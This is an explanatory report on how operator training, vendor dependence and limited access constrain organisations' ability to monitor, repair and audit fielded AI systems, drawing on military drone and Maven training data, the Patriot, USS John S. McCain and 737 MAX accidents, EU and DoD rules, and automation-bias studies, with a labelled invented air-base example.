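# Operator training and vendor dependence as limits on fielding complex AI systems safely

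## What an organisation needs to oversee an AI system after delivery

Fielding an artificial intelligence (AI) system means putting it into real use with the people, training and support it needs. Fielding continues after delivery for as long as anyone relies on the system. The operating organisation, such as a hospital, public agency or military unit, uses the system and is responsible for the results. Its operators run the system or act on its outputs in daily work. The term "vendor" covers the company that built, maintains or hosts the system and that company's subcontractors.

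Equipment can be delivered without units being able to use it well. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on his service as an Army aviation officer to describe the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone that the US Army paired with Apache helicopters from 2014. The drone performed poorly in wind and rain, it was badly integrated into the cockpit, and the helicopter crews were too busy to troubleshoot it. Some units deployed without their Shadows, yet the Army continued the programme until 2025.

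Testing before delivery cannot establish whether a system will keep working. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns test teams against generalising from particular tests, because small changes in input can alter an AI model's output and because developers change configurations quickly. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testing to continue while the system is in use, but the operating organisation may not have the people to do it.

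Four groups usually share the work after delivery. Operators watch the outputs and decide how to respond. The operating organisation's technicians maintain the equipment and make the repairs that their training and the contract allow. Vendor staff on site calibrate the system, replace parts and pass on the problems they cannot solve. The vendor's remote engineers, who may never visit, hold the model and its training data and send remote updates (changes to the software or model delivered over a network).

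*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts oversight duties into three layers: correcting single outputs as they appear, monitoring the system's behaviour over many cases, and enforcing legal and contractual obligations. In its hospital example, a radiologist overrides a wrong finding on a head scan, a clinical safety officer tracks the pattern of errors, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool and report to the vendor. The hospital can do all of this with its own staff, but it probably cannot retrain the tool and has to wait for the developer to do that.

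### Monitoring, repair and audit

Monitoring means continually comparing a system's behaviour and outputs with a standard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word for any measurement of a system in at least partial use. It distinguishes six things to measure: whether the system still does its job, whether its infrastructure keeps running, how people and the system work together, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society.

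Repair means restoring a system to the performance its users need. This may involve replacing a part in a machine, correcting a line of code in ordinary software, or training a learned model further.

In an audit, people who do not run the system from day to day examine it and its records. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, restates the general standard for US government audits, which is that the evidence must be sufficient and appropriate to give the findings a reasonable basis. Auditing overlaps with compliance monitoring, but the auditor works largely from stored evidence and should be independent of whoever produced it.

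Each task draws on knowledge, access, authority and time.

| Task | Knowledge | Access | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | What right and wrong outputs look like in local conditions | Live outputs, and an independent record of what really happened | Power to overrule an output or stop the system | Enough attention for each alert, and staff hours to look for patterns |
| Repair | How to trace a fault to a sensor, the software or the model, and how to correct it | Diagnostic tools, technical data and, for retraining, the model and its data | Legal and contractual right to change the system and return it to service | Downtime long enough to make the repair and test it |
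| Audit | How to draw a sample, test the system and judge it against the rules | Stored logs, version history and a way to run test cases | Right to demand records from the vendor and to report findings | Records that last until the audit, and staff free from daily duties |

Gaube and colleagues list the conditions for oversight in more detail. Warning signs must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. The overseer then needs permission, skill and willingness to act, and a remedy that is feasible at that moment. They applied these conditions to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and showed that people can use them to find unclear responsibilities. They did not measure whether organisations that meet the conditions suffer less harm.

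An organisation needs skilled staff, the authority to act and access to the system, and strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. For example, a skilled technician with the commander's permission can still do nothing about a model held on the vendor's server.

Short training limits what operators know about a system. According to Steckler, operators of the US Army's larger drones train for at least a year before real missions, while an Army course for small drones lasts three weeks. Ukrainian soldiers estimate that a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective with a small first-person-view drone. These figures are for learning to fly and do not show how long it takes to learn an AI model's weaknesses, but a three-week course can hardly leave much time for that.

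When a contractor maintains the system, the organisation loses access to the diagnostic tools and technical data, which stay with the vendor's staff. Its own technicians never open the system, so they gradually lose any skill they had in doing so.

Operators who have a limited understanding of an AI system lose authority over it in practice, even if they keep it formally. They may have every right to overrule the system but no grounds for doing so. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, also makes them less likely to intervene. Even when the other requirements for oversight are met, operators can lack the time for it, as the Apache crews did because they were already too busy with their own aircraft.

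The oversight gap is the measured difference between how much monitoring, repair or auditing a system needs and how much the operating organisation can do. A monitoring gap might be counted in posts without a qualified operator, a repair gap in days without a working system, and an audit gap in records that auditors need but cannot get. If an organisation needs 40 qualified operators and has 34, its monitoring gap is six posts.

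### How a learned model differs from ordinary equipment

When a radar mount cracks, a technician can compare it with the drawing, find the damaged part and replace it. Faults in older military software could be diagnosed in a similar way. ARI, an American policy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, points out in a 2026 paper that air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules. These systems have had tragic accidents, but engineers could trace afterwards why the software did what it did. The Department of Defense's guidebook treats hand-written AI of this kind as "just software" that poses no special testing problem.

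Developers train a learned model by showing it many examples and correcting its wrong answers. The training process adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. A model that recognises objects in images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and the Department of Defense notes that they generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem the model is solving. A technician therefore has no equivalent of an engineering drawing to consult, and even with the complete list of parameters would not find the one that made the model mistake a drone for a bird.

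A model's parameters do not wear out as metal does, but its performance can still fall when its inputs or surroundings change, which engineers call drift. ARI gives the hypothetical example of a model trained on overhead imagery of Houston, which would perform poorly over Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different. Outside the conditions of its training, a model can give wrong outputs with high confidence, so the operator gets no warning of the fault.

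Repair may then mean retraining. If a detector keeps missing a new type of drone, someone has to collect and label recordings of that drone, retrain the model, test it, and release a new version. The result is in effect a different model. According to the Department of Defense, testers also have to allow for chance, since several training runs on the same data can produce different models. Fixing one fault can also cause another. Steckler reports that when developers trained autonomous vehicles on crash data, the vehicles' evasive manoeuvres became so aggressive that they led to more crashes. A retrained detector must therefore be tested on the cases it used to get right as well as on the drone it used to miss.

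One update also changes every copy of the system. Mechanical units wear separately, so swapping in a spare often fixes the problem, but a spare detector with the same model has the same blind spot. A single correction can reach every site in a day, but a single mistake can spread just as fast and leave no healthy unit for comparison. This is also true of ordinary networked software. With a learned model, however, even the vendor cannot fully list how its behaviour has changed, and the customer's earlier test results describe a version that is no longer running.

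Technicians can still repair a detector's cables, lenses and power supplies in the usual way. People can also monitor a learned model without reading its parameters or being able to explain it. They can count how often it is wrong, provided that they can find out independently what really happened.

### An invented example: the drone detector at an air base

In this invented example, an air base relies on a drone detector built by a vendor. The figures are also invented, and are round to keep the arithmetic simple. A learned model flags likely drones from sensor data, and an operator decides whether to raise the alarm. The vendor keeps the model and updates it remotely. After each update, the operators train on the changes, and the base runs a local retest, testing the new version on its own cases before relying on it.

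| Feature of the air base | Value |
|---|---|
| Operator posts | 40 |
| Length of a posting | 24 months |
| Time for a new operator to qualify | 4 months |
| Training places | 10 at a time |
| Remote updates | One every 60 days |
| Training on the changes in each update | 5 days |
| Local retest of each update | 20 days |
| Confirmed drone flights | 20 a week |
| Serious faults | One per 180 days of running, on average |
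| Log records the vendor releases under the contract | 60 a year |

Over a year, that makes about six updates, two serious faults and 1,040 confirmed drone flights. A version that runs for 60 days will have, on average, a third of a serious fault. If such faults occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance that a version has none before it is replaced is e^(−1/3), or about 72 per cent. The base's technicians will therefore see no serious fault in most versions. Sixty days without one is rather weak evidence that a version is reliable, and the technicians get few chances to practise on a serious fault.

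### The case for relying on the vendor, and the case against

Those same numbers are a good reason to leave repair to the vendor. Two serious faults a year would be too few to keep a team of machine-learning engineers in practice, and the base would have to pay them year-round. A vendor serving twenty such bases would see about forty serious faults a year and could spread the cost of its engineers across the bases.

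Expertise is also scarce. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao and colleagues' NIST report lists hiring and training qualified AI staff as a barrier to monitoring. The report documents what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how often these difficulties occur. American defence has lately been losing such capacity. Steckler cites a cut of about 8 per cent in the department's civilian workforce and a 2025 memorandum that reduced the staff of the Pentagon's testing office by nearly 74 per cent.

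The speed of upgrades also matters, and customers that insist on doing every repair themselves may end up with an older and worse system. Ukraine has shortened its testing and approval of unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and Steckler credits constant hardware and software upgrades for part of an earlier American success with drones in Iraq. The Ukrainian example does not apply to every system, because it concerns cheap drones that soldiers can abandon if they perform poorly, whereas an air base cannot quickly replace its only detector.

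One obstacle to oversight is that customers cannot see clearly what they are using. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that they could not see what outside providers did with their data, and that vendors released new features faster than customers could arrange to monitor them. Cost is another obstacle. Officials told GAO that vendor lock, which is reliance on one supplier because the customer lacks the data, rights or skills to use another, can raise costs and lengthen repairs. They also said that demanding more data rights (the customer's legal rights to use and share technical data and software) than a programme needs can raise the price or drive bidders away.

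The objection that seems hardest to answer concerns responsibility. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. An air base is in that position if it must answer for a missed drone but can neither inspect the model nor decline a new version of it. The formal power to decline is not enough. A defence official told Steckler that a US warship captain put off an AI-based software update during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024 because he was unsure about using the system in combat. This is a single second-hand account, and it doesn't establish whether the delay was wise. The captain had the authority to delay the update but apparently lacked the knowledge to use that authority with confidence, so he had to choose between installing an update he did not trust and operating the ship without it.

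The arguments for depending on the vendor are mostly about repair. They are much weaker for monitoring, because the people at the base are the ones who can find out whether a drone really flew over the fence, and weaker still for audit, because a vendor working alone would be examining its own work. Both tasks still require things that the vendor holds, and the organisation should obtain these before it signs the contract. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a US defence checklist on responsible AI (RAI), has buyers settle documentation, usage rights, data access and access for model auditing during acquisition. It also has them agree with the supplier who answers for a failure, and budget for continuous monitoring and retraining. At the invented air base, someone agreed at that stage to accept 60 log records a year, perhaps without asking what an auditor could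 do with them.

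## Training operators and keeping them qualified

Most operators will never study machine learning. Their knowledge of how an AI system behaves, both when it works and when it fails, depends on a course, a manual and whatever practice their organisation gives them. That knowledge is lost when operators leave and goes out of date when the vendor changes the system.

### What training has to cover

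Training starts with normal use, which at the air base means reading the detector's display, comparing an alert with the cameras and the day's flight schedule, and raising the alarm through the right channel.

Failure modes are harder to teach. Cruickshank (2023), in *An AI-Ready Military Workforce*, proposes that every user of a military AI system learn the basic ideas behind it and how to recognise when it is malfunctioning. He adds that malfunctions depend heavily on the application, so a general course on AI cannot cover them. The base's operators, for example, might need to know that their detector confuses gulls with small drones at dusk, or misses drones that fly low over warm tarmac.

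Degraded operation means working without part of the system, for example when a sensor has failed or the network link is down. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, argues that US forces should expect poor connectivity or none in most future operations, and that training has fallen behind the technology. Leidos, Primer AI and two other companies supported his report, and defence suppliers have an interest in wider adoption, but the advice on connectivity would hold for any networked system. Operators have to learn which functions still work without a link and practise doing the job with no detector.

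To override a system, an operator needs to know the physical steps and how to confirm that they worked. Two people at neighbouring consoles also need to know which of them now has control.

Finally, operators need a rule for when to stop relying on the system. For example, the base could decide that if the system misses three of about 20 confirmed drone flights in a week, operators will switch to sentries and radar until someone finds the cause. The threshold is a matter of judgement, and the commander should set it in advance so that an operator doesn't have to during an attack.

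Cruickshank would have a much smaller group of technicians, rather than the operators, repair models. These technicians would learn to adjust models and check their data. He compares the arrangement to military medicine, in which every soldier learns emergency care but only a few train as surgeons.

### Course lengths and the share of users trained

The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for US commanders. In early 2026, Army instructors at Fort Leavenworth were planning an eight-hour course for its operators (U.S. Army, 2026). Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said the Army was fielding Maven so fast that it needed to deliver training as quickly as possible. By June the operator course lasted six hours, according to *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (DVIDS,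 2026), an Army account of a training visit to Puerto Rico. Twelve soldiers there took the Maven training in the week before an exercise.

The operator course concentrated on maps and layering data over them. The Army's description does not mention the errors Maven's models make, although the accompanying manual and its 70 tutorial videos may cover them. A longer course teaches "builders" to turn a unit's data into applications. DVIDS's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (2026) quotes an instructor from Fort Bragg who found that many soldiers lacked the skills to create the data sets their commanders wanted.

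| System | Course or stage | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Overview for senior leaders | 2 hours | DVIDS |
| Maven | Basic operator | 6 hours | DVIDS |
| Maven | Basic builder | 40 hours | DVIDS |
| Maven | Advanced builder (in development) | 10 days | DVIDS |
| Drones, US Marine Corps | Six separate courses | 2 to 15 days each | Steckler |
| Small drones, US Army | Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course | 3 weeks | Steckler |
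| First-person-view drones, Ukraine | Until minimally effective | About 3 months | Steckler |
| Larger drones, US Army | Before real missions | At least 1 year | Steckler |

The Maven courses mostly teach people to work with data and, like the short drone courses, leave little time to cover a model's weaknesses. Spending a quarter of the six-hour Maven course on failure modes would give an instructor 90 minutes to teach them.

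It is harder to find out how many users have taken a course. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. That count does not separate trained users from untrained ones. The Marine Corps, which had some 5,500 users in a single month last summer, has since opened Maven to all its commands under an agreement of 1 October. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that training materials are online and that the implementation plan will follow separately.

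In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered all staff to start using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial chatbots, at once and to make AI part of their daily work, according to a memo quoted in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The launch was so sudden that one senior Army official and their office wondered whether hackers had created the pop-up announcing it. Six months later the portal had 1.5 million users, and 50,000 people had signed up for training, with more on a waiting list, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Those sign-ups equal about 3.3 per cent of the users. The share that had finished this training was presumably lower, though some users may have learned elsewhere.

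Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* that the portal had reached 1.7 million users by September, about 500,000 of whom used it nearly every day. The June sign-ups equal only 10 per cent of even those heavy users. The totals are uncertain, since another official gave a figure of more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

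Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was not worried. He said that GenAI.mil had guardrails and clear policies, that its users were average employees and not combat staff, and that the rules resembled those for a web browser. This seems reasonable for drafting a job description, but he also gave the example of staff who draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Staff who use the chatbot that way need to know which of its statements to check.

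### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Three accidents show what happens when operators lack training more clearly than course lengths do. All three involved complex automation that followed rules written by engineers, not a learned model.

Patriot is an air-defence system whose radar and software can track and classify objects and automatically fire missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One battery hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and another hit a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

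The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The Tornado did not answer the electronic request to identify itself, probably because its own equipment had failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct access to the wider air picture. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired on the aircraft.

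The Patriot crew had completed their training. According to the board, Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had practised on generic threats and had little training on the threats particular to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

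In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units watching that traffic, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen. The board also criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the poor links between Patriot and other sensors. It wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing the software and displays as well as the training.

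John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the human side of the accidents for the Army and returned to it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He blamed designers for automating functions without enough thought about the job this left for the crew, and the Army for producing crews that trusted the automation uncritically. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training had not covered this. He also objected to training by drill, because a crew could master the drills without ever having to decide whether an ambiguous track was real. He thought supervising a system like Patriot required more expertise than operating a manual one.

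### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report in 2019.

The destroyer's touchscreen system let sailors transfer control of the steering and the propellers between bridge consoles. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed. During the handover the steering also went to the second console, and nobody noticed. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, although it worked throughout the incident. When the crew tried to slow down, the controls for the two propellers were no longer linked, so only one propeller slowed and the ship turned more sharply to port. The collision came about three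 minutes after the helmsman's report.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was weak oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The Navy's own review found that several sailors on watch did not understand how to transfer control between consoles, and that the people responsible for training them didn't understand it well either. Some were qualified sailors on temporary assignment from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had a considerably different steering system, and their training had not made up for the difference.

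Besides citing training, the NTSB concluded that the design of the touchscreen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The captain had ordered the crew to steer in a backup manual mode, in which one console could take over the steering without any confirmation from the other. The Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from one sensor on the nose triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to climb.

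Indonesia's transport safety committee found that the Lion Air pilots had no information about MCAS in their manuals or their training. Pilots who already flew the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course, without time in a simulator. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid a simulator requirement. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

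After the first crash, the US aviation regulator told airlines to use an existing emergency procedure, which included switching off the electric motor that moves the tail surface. The Ethiopian crew switched it off, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that should have replaced the motor. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had received written instructions for the emergency, but neither pilot had practised it in a simulator that reproduced MCAS.

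Investigators disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew could have done. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 concentrated on MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had started the emergency, but objected that the report contained too little about the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce speed.

People disagreed much less about the design. MCAS acted on a single sensor even though the aircraft had two. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds, but the NTSB found in 2019 that the company had not tested how they would react when several other warnings went off at once. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often it could act, and the regulator required simulator training.

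### Separating training failures from design failures

One way to separate training failures from design failures is to ask whether a well-trained operator could have prevented the accident in the time available, using the information on the display. On the McCain, someone who knew the consoles could have seen which one had steering control and taken it back, so training was probably the larger failure. The 737 MAX is closer to a design failure. Better training would have helped, but a safe aircraft should not need a pilot to counteract its software within seconds because one sensor has broken. The Patriot case falls in between. The crew could have learned to expect false alarms, but they would still have had a minute to decide about an aircraft that did not identify itself and that their display showed as a missile.

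Whether an accident is blamed on training or design affects who has to fix the problem. The operating organisation can change its own courses, but usually only the vendor can change the design. A vendor that blames training also moves the cost to its customer, so customers should ask for the evidence before accepting that explanation.

These accidents are useful for thinking about learned models, but investigators chose to examine them because they ended badly, so they don't show how often trained operators rescued a system that was about to fail. Operators of learned models also need to practise with local conditions and false alarms, and to retrain when their equipment changes. An operator who qualified on last month's model is in roughly the same position as the sailors from the Antietam, except that the new model may look exactly like the old one.

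Learned models also make operators harder to train. Boeing could have explained MCAS to pilots in a page or two, because engineers had written its rules, but the vendor of a learned model has no such rules to hand over. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) also warns that a model's performance may drift in ways operators can't detect. Instructors therefore have to teach from a list of failures that testers and users have found, and keep adding to it. They should tell operators that the list is incomplete.

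### Legal duties to train operators

The 2023 version of *DoD Directive 3000.09*, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires the US military services to certify that operators have been trained in a weapon's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. It also requires weapons to be designed so that trained operators can readily understand the controls and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Steckler points out that the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately loose, and that the directive was due for an update by September 2026.

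The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. GenAI.mil is plainly outside it. A drone detector that only alerts a person probably is too, unless the base connects it to a weapon.

The EU's AI Act covers civilian organisations such as hospitals and public agencies, and excludes systems that are solely for military or defence use. Three of its articles concern training:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
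|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (2024 text) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff have sufficient AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override outputs and stop it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Human overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

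The Act calls the operating organisation the deployer, and the vendor is usually the provider. The later dates come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The December 2027 date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The August 2028 date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Without the amendment, most of these duties would have applied from August 2026.

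The amendment also covered Article 4. The European Commission had proposed replacing the duty on companies and public bodies with a much weaker duty on governments to encourage AI literacy. Organisations should therefore check the amended wording rather than rely on summaries of the 2024 text.

Articles 14 and 26 divide responsibility between design and training, much as the accident investigators did. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to stay aware of automation bias. But neither the Act nor the directive sets a minimum number of hours, a pass mark or a deadline for retraining after an update. An organisation could plausibly claim that a six-hour course complies, and a regulator would have to argue about whether six hours was enough.

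### How many posts are qualified at the air base

A new operator at the air base spends the first four months of a 24-month posting qualifying. If newcomers arrive evenly through the year, about 33 of the 40 posts (83 per cent) have a qualified operator at any given time.

Each qualified operator also spends five days training on the changes in every 60-day update, which leaves 55 days in every 60 when the operator is both up to date and at work. The general formula is:

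Share qualified and current = (1 − course length ÷ posting length) × (1 − update training ÷ time between updates)

For the base, this gives (1 − 4/24) × (1 − 5/60) = 0.764, so about 31 of the 40 posts have an operator who is qualified and current. The monitoring gap is nine posts, even though the base has filled all 40.

| Change at the base | Qualified | Qualified and current | Posts out of 40 |
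|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 76% | 30.6 |
| Course takes 6 months | 75% | 69% | 27.5 |
| Postings last 12 months | 67% | 61% | 24.4 |
| Postings last 36 months | 89% | 81% | 32.6 |
| Updates arrive every 30 days | 83% | 69% | 27.8 |
| Updates arrive every 15 days | 83% | 56% | 22.2 |
| 6-month course, 12-month postings and 30-day updates | 50% | 42% | 16.7 |

The base loses about one and a half posts for each extra month of initial training. It loses six if postings are half as long or the course is twice as long, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two. More frequent updates have a small effect at first, but the losses grow. Shortening the interval between updates from 60 days to 30 loses about three posts, and shortening it from 30 to 15 loses more than five. The 30-day case is realistic because the Pentagon wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their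 release.

The table is based on every newcomer starting the course on arrival, which isn't always possible. With 10 training places and a four-month course, the base can qualify 30 people a year. Postings of 24 months bring 20 newcomers a year, so the course has more than enough places. Postings of 12 months would bring 40, and 10 of them would leave without qualifying. The base would then have about 18 qualified and current operators instead of the 24 in the table.

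If everyone took the update training in the same week, the base would have no operators for five days, six times a year. It could instead train them in four groups during the 20-day local retest, before the new version goes live. About 25 qualified operators would then be at work during those 20 days and 33 during the other 40, which still averages 31. But if the retest fails, the operators will have trained on a version the base does not use.

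Newcomers could instead qualify before they arrive. This would raise the share to 92 per cent, or about 37 posts, but someone would still have to pay for roughly 80 months of training a year. A change of supplier would undo much of the benefit, since everyone would have to qualify again.

The easiest way to improve the figure is to shorten the course. If the base replaced its four months of training with a six-hour course, the share of qualified and current operators would also rise to almost 92 per cent. The operators would know less than before, but the calculation does not measure what they know.

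## Testing what operators understand about the system

A course certificate shows that an operator attended and perhaps passed a quiz on the day, but not whether the operator can tell a good output from a bad one several months later, when the air base's vendor will have replaced the model. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had also completed their training.

To find out what operators understand, an organisation can test three abilities:

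- Predicting a failure means knowing, before an output appears, the conditions in which the system tends to be wrong, such as gulls at dusk.
- Noticing a failure means comparing an alert with the cameras or the flight schedule and seeing that it is wrong.
- Acting correctly means knowing whether to overrule the alert, call a technician or switch to sentries and radar.

An operator can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone may be able to list the detector's known weaknesses in a classroom and still fail to recognize a false alarm caused by a gull at the end of a night shift. Another operator may spot the error but not know who has the authority to cancel the alarm.

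The test also has to count both the faulty outputs an operator accepts and the correct ones they reject. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which an overseer looks for evidence of a fault among many normal outputs. An operator who challenged every output would be useless despite catching every fault. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the unjustified rejection of a machine's advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

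### How often experts follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had invented the product and prepared the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

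In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a bulge that can burst.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, false AI finding |
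|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it fully protected senior readers only on the brain scans. Each brain-scan percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the difference between the experiments could be partly due to chance.

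The mammogram figures compare how radiologists did with right and wrong advice, but don't show how the same radiologists would have done alone. The aneurysm experiment does show this, because every reader judged the scans with and without advice. Neither experiment measures how often clinicians make mistakes at work. The advice was wrong on 30 per cent of the later mammograms, which is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product.

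Warning people about a system may not be enough to protect them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even when they had heard that the system was unreliable.

### Whether knowing about AI helps

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it in a military task, using a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers also scored each person's AI background, combining knowledge, familiarity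 and experience.

The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background. It peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore increase people's reliance on AI before further knowledge reduces it.

Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, so switching doesn't always show automation bias. The researchers could randomise the advice but not people's AI background, so those who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways. The top of the curve is probably based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

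In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the comparison group. The rates are 14 and 23 per cent in the paper's tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text.

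The cadets switched more often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent) than when told it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. However, the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. An operator could similarly trust a detector because the vendor calls it well tested, even if that description is no guide to the detector's accuracy.

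The comparison cannot show that West Point's training made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody assigned people to the academy at random, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people with perfect practice scores switched less after AI advice than people who got every practice round wrong (18 per cent against more than 25 per cent). The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they could see the answer for themselves. If so, the air base might gain more from teaching operators to recognise drones than from teaching them about AI.

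Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course was more than three times as long as the Maven operator course and taught them to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases, and this group's diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. The trial shows that doctors could still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but it can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

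### Whether operators lose the underlying skill

Operators who can no longer do the task without the system will struggle to notice its mistakes. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for this loss of skill, because doctors can switch off the AI that marks possible growths on the screen and count how many they still find.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

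This before-and-after design shows that detection fell but not that AI caused the drop. The centres also became busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those that used AI. Doctors with less time for each patient may find fewer growths.

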